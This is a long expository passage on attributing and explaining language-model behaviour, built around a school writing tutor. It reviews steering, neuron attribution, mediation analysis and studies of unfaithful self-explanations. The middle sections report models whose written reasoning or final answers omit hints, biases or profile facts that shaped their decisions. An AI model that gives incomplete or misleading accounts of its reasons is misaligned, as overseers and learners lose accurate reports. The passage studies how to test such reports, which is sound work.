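*Reading Between the Prompts* applied steering to traits that models infer about their users. It used 14,000 conversations built from templates, each with an introduction and six further turns. In the introduction, users either stated a demographic fact, such as being 16 years old, or gave none. In the later turns, they asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations mentioned neutral items, such as bread, and others items that fit a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian users.

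The conversations covered 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B with four measures:

- a probe that read the user's group from the hidden state after the inserted text "I think the race of this user is", or the same text with another attribute
- the surprisal of each group's name after that text, which is its negative log-probability, so the lowest value marks the model's best guess
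- a direct question, such as "What is my race?"
- an indirect request, such as "Write a story about me attending a cultural festival from my culture"

When users stated a fact and kept to neutral topics, the models mostly retained it. After six turns, the correct age group still had the lowest surprisal in about 90 percent of conversations. The probe did worse on OLMo, where its accuracy for age fell to 67 percent.

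When users didn't state their identity, stereotyped topics changed what the models inferred about them. For Gemma, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of cases after conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral conversations. For Llama, the rate rose from 0 to 24.6 percent.

When asked directly about these guesses, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of their answers. But in response to the indirect request for a story about a festival, Llama described Korean street food and K-pop. A school that only asks its tutor what it assumes about a learner could miss an inference that shows up in the feedback.

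Stating an identity didn't always prevent the inference. When White or non-binary users mentioned items that fit another group's stereotype, Gemma's probe classified them as the stereotyped group in 56 to 74 percent of cases and as the stated group in 24 to 39 percent. Llama's probe made this error less often, but it still gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of cases. In Gemma's answers to indirect requests, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points.

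To correct these errors, the researchers steered the models with the probe's weights, using the procedure from Chen and colleagues' dashboard study. They multiplied the weights for the stated group by a factor N and added the result to the hidden states at several layers. The stated group then had the lowest surprisal in more than 77 percent of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. The models also mentioned that group more often in their answers. When N was too large, they answered with only the group's name.

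For users who had stated nothing, the researchers steered the model toward the probe's "no information" category. This mostly failed, and answers to indirect requests mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before steering.

The successful steering shows that these directions can change what a model writes about its user. It is weaker evidence that an inferred race led to the Korean food in Llama's story. Strong steering toward the stated group can override a stereotype whatever caused it, and the attempt to neutralize the inference did not work. Llama could also have chosen Korean food directly from the foods and hobbies in the earlier turns, without inferring anything about the user.

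### Tracing a trait to single neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace responses to single neurons instead of whole hidden states. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes on the way to updating the hidden state. The method scores neuron v on input x as:

Attr(v) = v(x) × ∂m/∂v

The target m can be the model's raw score for a token or the difference between two such scores. The method calculates the gradient on a copy of the model in which linear approximations replace the nonlinear steps, so it needs only one backward pass.

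In one example, Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons with high scores, and they picked 23 that had informative descriptions. When they suppressed the neurons related to Texas, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing one neuron related to state capitals could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

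The paper extends this method to what a model infers about its user, which earlier work on neuron circuits had not studied. To find the neurons behind a trait, a researcher needs conversations with known labels and calculates for each neuron:

AUROC = P(Attr(v) for a conversation with the label > Attr(v) for one without it)

A value of 0.5 means the neuron's score doesn't distinguish the two groups, while a value near 0 or 1 means it separates them almost perfectly.

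For the tutor, m would be the raw score for "spelling" minus the raw score for "argument". A neuron that responds to learners' essays but doesn't affect this difference scores zero on every essay, so the method doesn't select it, though a probe might use it. The essays still need to be matched as they would be for a probe. Otherwise, a neuron that responds to misspelled words could also separate the groups. The researcher should then set the selected neurons to their average values and count how many responses still open with spelling.

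Descriptions of neurons can mislead. Arora and colleagues found a neuron that contributed to the answer when a sum ended in 7, but its automatically generated description was about years in texts on American presidents. Similarly, a description such as "non-native writing" would not prove that a neuron plays that role in the tutor's feedback.

### How much of an effect passes through the direction

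Mediation analysis divides an effect into the part that passes through a given intermediate step and the part that doesn't. In the earlier example, the profile line raised the share of responses that open with spelling from 0.35 to 0.65. Some of this rise may pass through the model's internal direction for English learners. The rest may have other causes. For example, the word "language" in the line may make comments on spelling more likely.

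The tester runs the essay without line D and records the position z₀ along the direction. They then run it with the line but hold the position at z₀:

h′ = h + (z₀ − z)d

Suppose 0.47 of the responses now open with spelling.

| | Direction at its value without the line | Direction at its value with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Without line D | 0.35 | |
| With line D | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The line's total effect is 0.30, as before. Holding the direction fixed reduces the line's effect to 0.47 − 0.35 = 0.12. If the effects are additive, the remaining 0.18 passes through the direction.

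The tester can check that condition by filling the empty cell, running the prompt without the line but with the direction set to the value it has when the line is present. If the effects add up, the share will be 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.53. If it is only 0.40, the direction raises the share by 0.05 without the line and by 0.18 with it. Most of the 0.18 would then depend on the line and the direction together, so it would be wrong to attribute the 0.18 to the direction alone.

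The calculation also relies on three other assumptions:

- The direction contains only the learner trait. If it also reflects how formal the essay is, some of the 0.18 may belong to formality.
- The direction contains the whole trait. If other tokens or layers hold a copy that the model can still use, 0.18 is too low.
- The altered hidden state is close enough to normal ones for the model to work as usual.

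With 40 responses per cell, the 95 percent interval for the 0.18 estimate would run from about −0.03 to 0.39, so the tester needs more responses to estimate this effect than to estimate the line's total effect. To study an inferred trait, the tester can do the same calculation with the original essay and the copy with corrected articles and verb forms, instead of the prompts with and without line D.

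In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used mediation analysis to study how a model decides not to answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They steered the model with a vector equal to its average hidden state for 25 high-confidence questions minus the average for 25 low-confidence ones. Abstentions fell from 66.5 percent under the strongest steering toward low confidence to 7.0 percent under the strongest steering toward high confidence.

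Kumaran and colleagues considered two intermediate steps. M₁ is the shift in confidence from abstaining toward the real options. M₂ is the change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence. With X as the steering strength, they fitted:

M₁ = a₁X + error

M₂ = a₂X + error

log-odds of abstaining = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

The product a₁b₁ is the effect through confidence, a₂b₂ is the effect through the changed rule, and c′ is the remaining effect. Kumaran and colleagues computed intervals by resampling the questions with replacement and repeating the analysis 1,000 times. The effect through confidence was −0.55, with an interval from −0.65 to −0.47, and the effect through the rule was −0.22. The total effect was −0.82, of which they attribute 67.1 percent to confidence and 26.2 percent to the rule.

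With the unexplained effect of −0.32, the three parts add up to −1.09 instead of −0.82. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the log-odds scale and treat the percentages as relative contributions. A bigger concern is that M₁ is very close to the outcome. The model chose whichever option had the highest probability, and M₁ measures how far steering moved probability from abstaining to the best real option, so a large share for M₁ was almost guaranteed. A tester would make the same mistake by using the probability of the word "spelling" as the intermediate step toward a spelling comment.

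They also measured the intermediate steps rather than setting them, so steering could have changed something else that affected both confidence and abstention. In the tutor example, the tester sets the direction's value, which avoids this problem if the direction contains only the learner trait.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even if steering changes the feedback, the vector may not be the model's own representation of an English learner. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors can have the same effect. For small changes, the output after steering is approximately:

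output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

J is a table of how quickly each token's raw score changes with each number in the hidden state. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the output, then Jv₀ = 0, and adding v + v₀ to the hidden state has exactly the same effect as adding v. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) gives the same result, so nobody can tell from the output which of the two vectors represents the trait.

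Venkatesh and Kurapath took working steering vectors for five traits, including politeness and formality, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and added random vectors at right angles to them. They then used classifiers to score the responses for each trait. Scores with the original and altered vectors differed by an average of 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, which they count as negligible. Vectors from two extraction methods also had similar effects, although some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions.

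However, the altered vectors did change the models' outputs. In a separate test, adding a random vector of the same length to Qwen's steering vector moved the raw token scores about as far as steering itself had. The classifiers didn't detect these changes because they measured only one trait. The experiments show that many vectors can make a response equally polite, but not that those vectors otherwise have the same effects. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on these tests, though it holds only approximately and for small changes.

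Venkatesh and Kurapath added random parts to a vector that already worked, and Srivastav's random vectors had almost no effect on Qwen's language, so these results don't show that a random vector works on its own. Steering is still a valid way to change behavior, and Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limitation as "representational, not functional".

A school can therefore report that changing the hidden states along one direction reduced spelling comments from 65% to 47% of responses. It can't conclude from this alone that the model had classified the writer as an English learner. The evidence for that conclusion is stronger if the direction also predicts whether the writers of new essays are English learners, if replacing hidden states with those from a matched essay has a similar effect, and if steering changes other things the trait should affect, such as how often the tutor explains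 difficult words.

### Testing with text alone

A school that can't access hidden states can change the clues in the essay instead. It removes line D, keeps the four misspelled words, corrects the articles and verb forms, and generates many responses to each version. As with random vectors, it also needs a control for the editing itself, such as the same number of changes that replace words with synonyms. These are invented results:

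| Version, without line D | Spelling first |
|---|---|
| Original essay | 0.35 |
| Articles and verb forms corrected | 0.20 |
| Same number of words replaced with synonyms | 0.34 |
| Original essay, with "I grew up speaking English" in an earlier turn | 0.22 |
| Corrected essay, with the same sentence in an earlier turn | 0.20 |

The first three rows show that the missing articles and unusual verb forms lead to more spelling comments. But the model might be commenting on errors because the essay has many of them, without inferring anything about the writer.

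The last two rows help separate these explanations. The added sentence leaves every error in place but contradicts the inference that the writer is learning English. It cuts spelling comments on the original essay from 0.35 to 0.22 and has no effect on the corrected essay. We would expect this pattern if the model had inferred the trait and used it. If the sentence had changed nothing, the inference could still have played a role, since *Reading Between the Prompts* found that models sometimes kept a stereotyped guess after the user had stated another identity.

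## What the system itself reports about its reasons

The easiest way to find out why a tutor commented on spelling is to use the information the system already provides. A learner can ask the tutor for its reasons, a school can read the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and some products list sources below a response. All of these reports can be wrong or incomplete, and testing them takes the same kind of experiment as testing any other attribution.

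### Testing the model's own explanation

When a learner asks why the feedback starts with spelling, the model generates its explanation as new text, based on the prompt, the feedback and the question. This process does not guarantee that the explanation matches the computation that produced the feedback.

Suppose the tutor replies that the four misspelled words distract readers from the argument, and doesn't mention the profile line (D). The tester changes each factor separately and measures the share of new responses that open with spelling. For both of the invented tutors described earlier, removing line D lowers the share from 0.65 to 0.35. Correcting the misspelled words instead lowers it to 0.02 for Tutor 1 but only to 0.40 for Tutor 2.

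The misspelled words do cause Tutor 1's spelling comments, since correcting them removes nearly all of the comments. But an explanation that cites only those words is incomplete, because removing the line also lowers the share by 0.30. The same explanation is more misleading for Tutor 2, where the line has a slightly larger effect than the misspelled words.

The tester should also ask for the explanation in a conversation without line D. If the tutor gives the same explanation either way, the explanation can't show whether the line mattered.

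This kind of test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased models toward particular answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The models changed their answers but didn't mention the bias in their explanations.

An explanation could omit many factors in a prompt, so the tester has to choose which ones to change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They used a language model to read 30 inputs and suggest factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, the software generated two versions of every input and compared the decisions. It reported a hidden bias if the factor shifted decisions significantly but the tested model mentioned it in its reasoning in at most 30 percent of the pairs where the decision changed.

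Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when they included a sentence linking the applicant to a minority religion. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other. The model cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the pairs where the decision changed.

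That percentage may make the reasoning look worse than it is. The p-value for the 2,500 applications implies that the decision changed in about 350 pairs, some 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 against. If random changes are equally likely in both directions, about 260 of the changes could be random, 130 in each direction. A model that cited religion only in the other 90 pairs would cite it in 26 percent of the changed pairs, and the software would still report a hidden bias. The shift in approvals is good evidence that religion affected the decisions, but a change in a single pair doesn't show that religion affected that applicant's decision.

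### Whether explanations help predict behavior

An incomplete explanation can still contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanation helps other models predict its next decision. They gave a predictor one case, the model's answer to it and a similar case, and asked how the model would answer the second case. The predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The normalized gain is:

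G = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.82, the gain is 0.07/0.25 = 0.28, which means the explanation corrects 28 percent of the predictor's errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent across the models.

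They also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that outsiders lack. But the other models' explanations still produced 88 to 95 percent of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that a capable outsider could also have guessed.

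Some explanations were misleading. For 5 to 15 percent of the pairs, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it steered the car into the men.

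The gain also varied by subject, from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes. All these tasks had two possible answers, and Mayne and colleagues describe free text as an open problem. A tester could still apply the method to the tutor's choice between spelling and argument.

The predictors in this study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models, although the size of the gain depended strongly on how they constructed the test questions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model acting as the predictor can make its predictions without using the explanation. Comparing the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation, as Mayne and colleagues did, controls for what it could have guessed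 anyway.

### Training a model to describe its decision rules

Researchers can train models to describe their decisions more accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to follow decision rules that the models could not have guessed. The models learned to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, such as a buyer comparing two condos by ceiling height and four other attributes. For each person, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

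They then used 50 new choices per person to estimate the weights the models actually applied, and in separate conversations asked the models to state their weights. The table gives the correlation between the stated and estimated weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the new weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
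| Preferences the researchers had not trained, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row rules out common sense as the source of the accurate reports. The last two rows show that the training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not put into the models. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models examined their own processes or had instead learned accurate self-descriptions along with the choices. Both models are old, and the training covered only one type of decision.

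If the tutor accurately reports that it gives grammar twice the weight of argument, the report describes its feedback in general but doesn't show why one learner got a particular comment. To check the report, the school would need to vary grammar and argument across many essays and estimate the weights from the tutor's choices.

### What written reasoning discloses

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can affect the answer because the model has them in its context when it responds, but they may leave out other things that affect the answer.

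Researchers usually test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer by planting a hint in a question and looking for cases where the answer changes to the hinted one. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before, and an answer key obtained without permission.

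The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 70 percent. The rate ranged from 40 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size. It also depended heavily on who did the judging. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with keyword rules backed by three other language models:

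| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keyword rules and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 36% | 69% |
| A professor's opinion | 54% | 97% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 70% | 60% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 78% | 81% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79% | 88% |

The hint that gave a professor's opinion had the second-lowest disclosure rate with one judge and the highest with the other. Keyword rules count any mention of a hint, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A school that tests its tutor should therefore decide beforehand whether disclosure includes repeating a line from the student's profile ("The student is an English language learner") or requires giving it as a reason ("so I will start with spelling").

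DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75 percent of the hints in Young's test, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Such percentages depend on the test used and are not fixed properties of a model.

Learners often see only the final answer, which discloses much less than the reasoning text. Using a simple keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 88 percent of the reasoning texts but only 29 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, the gap means that a school should save the reasoning if the model's provider makes it available.

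Even when the disclosure rate is high, the absence of a line from the model's reasoning is only weak evidence that the line had no effect. Suppose line D changes the tutor's opening in 30 percent of responses, and the model cites the line in its reasoning in 70 percent of those and in no others. If the reasoning doesn't mention the line, the probability that the line changed the opening is still 0.09/(0.09 + 0.70), or 11 percent. With a disclosure rate of 36 percent, it would be 22 percent.

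*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and warns that a mention can mislead if the hint had no influence. The tester should therefore first find the line's effect by running many essays with and without it, then read the reasoning for the pairs where the opening changed. As in the loan example, some of those changes will be random.

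### Facts from a profile and facts the model inferred

The hints in these tests were short statements next to the question, whereas a tutor may get facts about a learner from a stored profile or infer them. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared such cases by giving 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences or background, such as whether the user was an expert or a novice. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, and it was either summarized directly or left as raw material such as emails and browser history.

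For all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to adapt the answer when the information came from a tool. The same was true when the model had to infer the preference. If F is the share of responses that follow the preference, and d is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision to do so, the undisclosed share is:

U = F × (1 − d)

For example, if 43 percent of responses follow the preference and 60 percent of those have no record of the decision in the reasoning, U is 0.43 × 0.60, or 26 percent of all responses. U was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. It was also about 5 points higher on average when the model inferred the preference than when it read a summary.

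Part of the difference may be due to chance rather than poor disclosure. An answer that takes a side on a two-sided question can match the user's preference by coincidence. If information from tools influences answers less, more of the matches are coincidences, and reasoning that omits the preference is accurate in those cases.

Gema and colleagues also instructed the models to state where each relevant piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in disclosure between information from tools and information from user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because disclosure of information from the user's message got worse. An author who adds such an instruction to a tutor's prompt should therefore measure its effect on the model the tutor uses.

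### Ratings of teaching and the sentences behind them

Explanations of grades often point to particular sentences. Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding the sentences behind ratings of teachers' feedback in *From Scoring to Explanations*. They used 6,005 transcript segments from elementary mathematics lessons, 4,775 for training and 1,230 for testing. Expert observers had rated the segments from 1 to 7.

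Eight small models, fine-tuned on the training segments, produced ratings, and SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values, ranked the sentences by their contribution to those ratings. Nine larger language models rated the segments from a prompt with examples. In response to a separate prompt, they listed the ten most influential sentences as their rationales, without any written argument.

The researchers then removed the ten sentences one at a time and had the same model rate the segment again. For the fine-tuned models with SHAP, the average change per sentence ranged from 0.005 to 0.033 points. For the language models with their own lists, it ranged from 0.003 to 0.039, and Qwen3 235B's list had the largest effect. For six of the models, removing random sentences of similar length changed the rating by less than 0.01 points per sentence.

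The two methods rarely chose the same sentences. The Jaccard similarity between their lists (the number of shared sentences divided by the number of distinct sentences across both lists) averaged 0.085. With ten sentences in each list, that means one or two in common. The rank correlation was 0.06.

The rationales failed in several ways:

- Some lists contained invalid sentence numbers or the wrong number of sentences, even after up to ten attempts.
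- The list from Mistral Small changed its rating by only 0.003 points per sentence, compared with 0.002 for random sentences.
- Removing the sentences chosen by language models barely changed the ratings of the fine-tuned models.

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful than the language models' rationales, but their evidence is weaker than it seems. Averaged over the models in each group, the effects were almost the same, at 0.018 points for SHAP and 0.017 for the rationales. Positive and negative changes also cancel out in these averages. SHAP did better when the researchers removed both kinds of lists from the input to the same fine-tuned models, but the language models had chosen sentences to explain their own ratings, not the fine-tuned models' ratings. The researchers did not run SHAP on the language models, so they could not compare how the two methods explain the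 same language model's rating.

The ratings were also poor. The best fine-tuned model was off by 0.96 points on average, the same error as giving every segment the median rating. Even if an explanation faithfully identifies the sentences behind a rating, the rating may hardly distinguish good feedback from bad.

The results are still a reason not to show a teacher or learner a model's list of "most influential" sentences without checking it first. One easy check is to remove the listed sentences and compare the effect with that of removing random ones.

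### ChatGPT's list of memory sources

Some products show which stored information contributed to a response. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, a list called Sources may appear below a response that uses personal context. The list can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. Depending on the source, users can open it, mark it as relevant or not, correct or delete a saved memory, or delete a chat. OpenAI says the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

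The "Don't mention this again" control reduces future references to a fact but leaves the original source in place. Deleting a chat may leave a saved memory that ChatGPT created from it, so a learner who wants to remove an outdated fact may need to delete both the chat and the memory.

An item can be on a list of retrieved material without influencing the response. The model may not use it, or the same information may appear elsewhere in the prompt or in the model's weights.

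A response can also depend on things the software didn't retrieve, such as the author's instructions, the wording of the essay or a trait the model inferred. Stored facts can affect a response indirectly too. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use details such as the user's location to write a web search. This could then determine which pages the model reads, even if the location doesn't appear in a list of those pages.

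A tester can check a listed memory by deleting or editing it and comparing the responses before and after. Repeating the comparison with a memory that ChatGPT did not list checks whether the list omitted something that affected the response. OpenAI also offers a temporary chat without personalization, which shows how ChatGPT responds without memories and custom instructions.

### Where stored memories come from

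A learner may not recognize a listed memory, because the system usually stores memories without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 users. They found that ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the entries without an explicit request to remember something. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", which could miss requests worded differently, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found almost the same share in a larger set.

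About 28 percent of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52 percent described something psychological, such as a wish or a fear. Dash and colleagues consider most entries faithful and report that 84 percent were grounded in what users had written. They based that figure on words each entry shared with the user's whole history, but a long history contains most common words anyway.

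GPT-4o's judgments of whether each entry followed from the conversations are more useful. GPT-4o rated 77 percent of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. Some low ratings may be wrong because GPT-4o could not read the files users had uploaded.

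A model can store a trait about a user without its later responses depending on it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models with a chat in which the user made a passing remark that suggested anxiety about numbers or forms. The models recorded it in their notes in 78 to 100 percent of cases. The researchers then measured how often later answers left out important information.

Adding the remark to the earlier chat clearly increased the omission rate only for DeepSeek, by 8 percentage points. For Gemini, having any earlier chat raised the rate from 16 to 27 percent, and the remark had no significant further effect. A source list naming the stored anxiety would therefore have given the wrong cause for most of Gemini's added omissions.

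### When a self-report needs a test

A school can relay a self-report without a test if it can check the statement directly and the statement would be true whatever caused the response. The school needs a test before it relays a claim about what did or didn't influence the response.

| Report | Can be passed on after a direct check | Needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor's explanation | "These four words are misspelled" | "The feedback starts with spelling because of these four words" |
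| Written reasoning | "The reasoning mentions your profile" | "Your profile did not affect the feedback" |
| List of sources | "The system retrieved this lesson" | "This lesson led to the comment" |

The test matters most when the response affects a grade or may depend on a personal attribute, or when the report lists something as having no influence. Before running the test, the school should decide how large an effect it will tolerate from a factor the report omits. The school can pass on the claim if changing the cited factor clearly changes the response and the whole confidence interval for each omitted factor's effect stays below that limit.

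## Explaining a tutoring or grading decision to the learner

The eighth-grader whose feedback began "Look at your spelling" needs to know what in her essay prompted the comment, what the tutor assumed about her, how to correct that assumption if it's wrong, and what to do next. She doesn't need to know how the tutor works. Attribution can help answer the first two questions. She needs a school procedure for correcting the assumption, and someone has to read the essay to decide what she should do next.

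### Why scores and highlighted words are not enough

In the earlier experiment, removing the profile line (D) lowered the share of responses that opened with spelling from 0.65 to 0.35, a drop of 0.62 in log-probability. A display reading "Profile, line 3: 0.62" would be accurate, but the learner couldn't tell from it whether 0.62 is a lot, what is written about her on that line, or whom to ask about it.

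Highlighting words in the essay can leave out important reasons for the grade. The software can mark the four misspelled words, but the essay's main weakness is that its argument has no evidence, and the software can't highlight missing text. The profile line also isn't part of the essay, so nothing on her screen would show its effect.

Another model can explain the scores in words. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that does this for OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On one page, ELIA calculates how strongly each prompt token affected each response token and shows the results as a heatmap. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, uses the heatmap and a list of the highest scores to write an explanation for non-experts.

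Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its three pages. Novices got 95 percent right and experts 100 percent. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the explanations helped people with little experience. But they report no comparison group without the explanations, and the questions may have been easy. Even with the written explanation, the heatmap got the study's lowest rating for ease of use.

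ELIA also splits each explanation into separate claims and checks them against the scores. On the heatmap page, 181 of 204 claims passed, but a pass can be very weak evidence that a claim is true. In an example about the capital of France, one claim was that the word "of" connected "capital" to "France" and so ensured the answer "Paris". ELIA marked this claim as verified because the word's average score, 0.15, was above a threshold of 0.08. The score shows that "of" had some measured influence, but not what the word did.

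The same step could turn a high score for line D into "The tutor wanted to support your language development", although no score measures intent. A school can avoid this by writing its explanations in advance and allowing each one only when a specific test supports it.

### Learner models that students can open and correct

Tutoring software kept records of what students knew long before language models existed. An open learner model is a record of this kind that the student can see. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis, 2018) distinguishes models that students can only view, models they can negotiate with the system, and models they can edit freely. It also lists four questions for designers from Bull and Kay: why to open the model, which parts to show, how students can use or change it, and who else can see it.

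In one system that lets students negotiate their assessments, a student who disagrees first sees the evidence, such as earlier answers that suggest a misconception. If she still disagrees, she can answer a few targeted questions to change the assessment. Students trusted a fully editable version less, especially beginners who doubted their own judgment.

*Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today's learner models* (Bull, 2016) describes several other designs. Mr Collins, a language-learning system from 1995, stores the student's view of her knowledge next to the system's and keeps both if the disagreement can't be resolved. EI-OSM leaves unresolved disagreements to the teacher. It also accepts objections to the evidence itself, for example that a visually impaired student took a test printed in the standard font size, which could not have been inferred from the answers.

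The evidence that students learn from seeing a system's estimates of their knowledge is encouraging, but there is not much of it. CALMsystem showed 25 children aged 10 and 11 its estimates of their science knowledge as smiley faces. All of them became better at judging what they knew, and those who could also discuss the estimates with a chatbot improved more. In another study, 110 children tended to raise the system's estimates of their knowledge rather than lower them, so a school can't accept every correction unchecked. Bull calls most of these studies quite limited. *Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education* (Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies and reports benefits for motivation and self-assessment, but it groups the findings by theme and does not estimate an average effect.

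The writing tutor differs from these systems in two ways. First, a few questions can test whether a student understands fractions, but to find out whether her English-learner designation is still correct, the school has to check its records and ask her or her family. Second, the older systems adapt by fixed rules. One of them marked passages with explanations such as "This was included because your level was: basic", which was true because a rule had used the recorded level to select the passage. A language model has no such rule, so the school has to measure whether line D had an effect before it can write a similar sentence.

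### Experiments on explaining a tutor's hints

In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) tested whether students benefit when a tutor explains its hints. Their tutor teaches an algorithm for solving constraint problems, which require finding values that satisfy several conditions at once. It compares a student's clicks with patterns from 110 earlier users and predicts whether she will learn a lot or a little. If it predicts she will learn little, it gives her a hint, such as to use the Reset button less.

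Students in the explanation group could click "Why am I delivered this hint?" and open up to six pages. Some pages gave reasons, such as the patterns that had matched the student's behavior, and others showed the arithmetic, such as the rankings of 98, 87 and 18 that determined which hint came first. The explanations matched the tutor's procedure because the software generated them from the same rules and weights that it used to choose the hint.

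Conati and colleagues recruited 72 university students, who took a test before and after using the tutor. They excluded 25 students who never received a hint and 6 who never opened an explanation. That left 24 students with explanations and 17 without.

| Outcome | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the possible improvement achieved | 0.49 | 0.45 (no significant difference) |
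| Trust in the hints | Higher | |
| Rating of the hints as helpful | Higher | |
| Wish to have the hints again | Higher | |
| Rating of own understanding of why hints appeared | No significant difference | |

Students' trust rose, but their learning and their sense that they understood the hints did not improve significantly. A school therefore can't treat learners' trust as evidence that an explanation worked. Leaving out the six students who ignored the explanations may have inflated the ratings, since some of those students had not wanted the hints.

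Students mostly read the reasons, the first two pages of which received about two-thirds of all page views. Nobody opened the page on how the software calculated a hint's rank, but that page was also the hardest to reach, so students may have skipped it as much because of its position as its content.

The effect of explanations on learning seemed to depend on conscientiousness, a trait that includes self-control and planning. Students low in it tended to learn more with explanations, while those high in it tended to learn less. However, Conati and colleagues tested whether the effect varied with any of 11 characteristics. If it varied with none of them and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 32 percent chance of at least one result this strong (p = 0.035).

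Strong readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, while weaker readers found them more confusing. This result comes from an even larger set of tests, but it is relevant here because a long English text about line D could be hardest to read for the learners the line describes.

In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) followed up with students low in conscientiousness and in "need for cognition", an inclination toward demanding mental work. For 20 students, the first page of the explanation opened with the hint, and those who closed it within 27 seconds got a request to stay. The other 16 had to open the explanation themselves.

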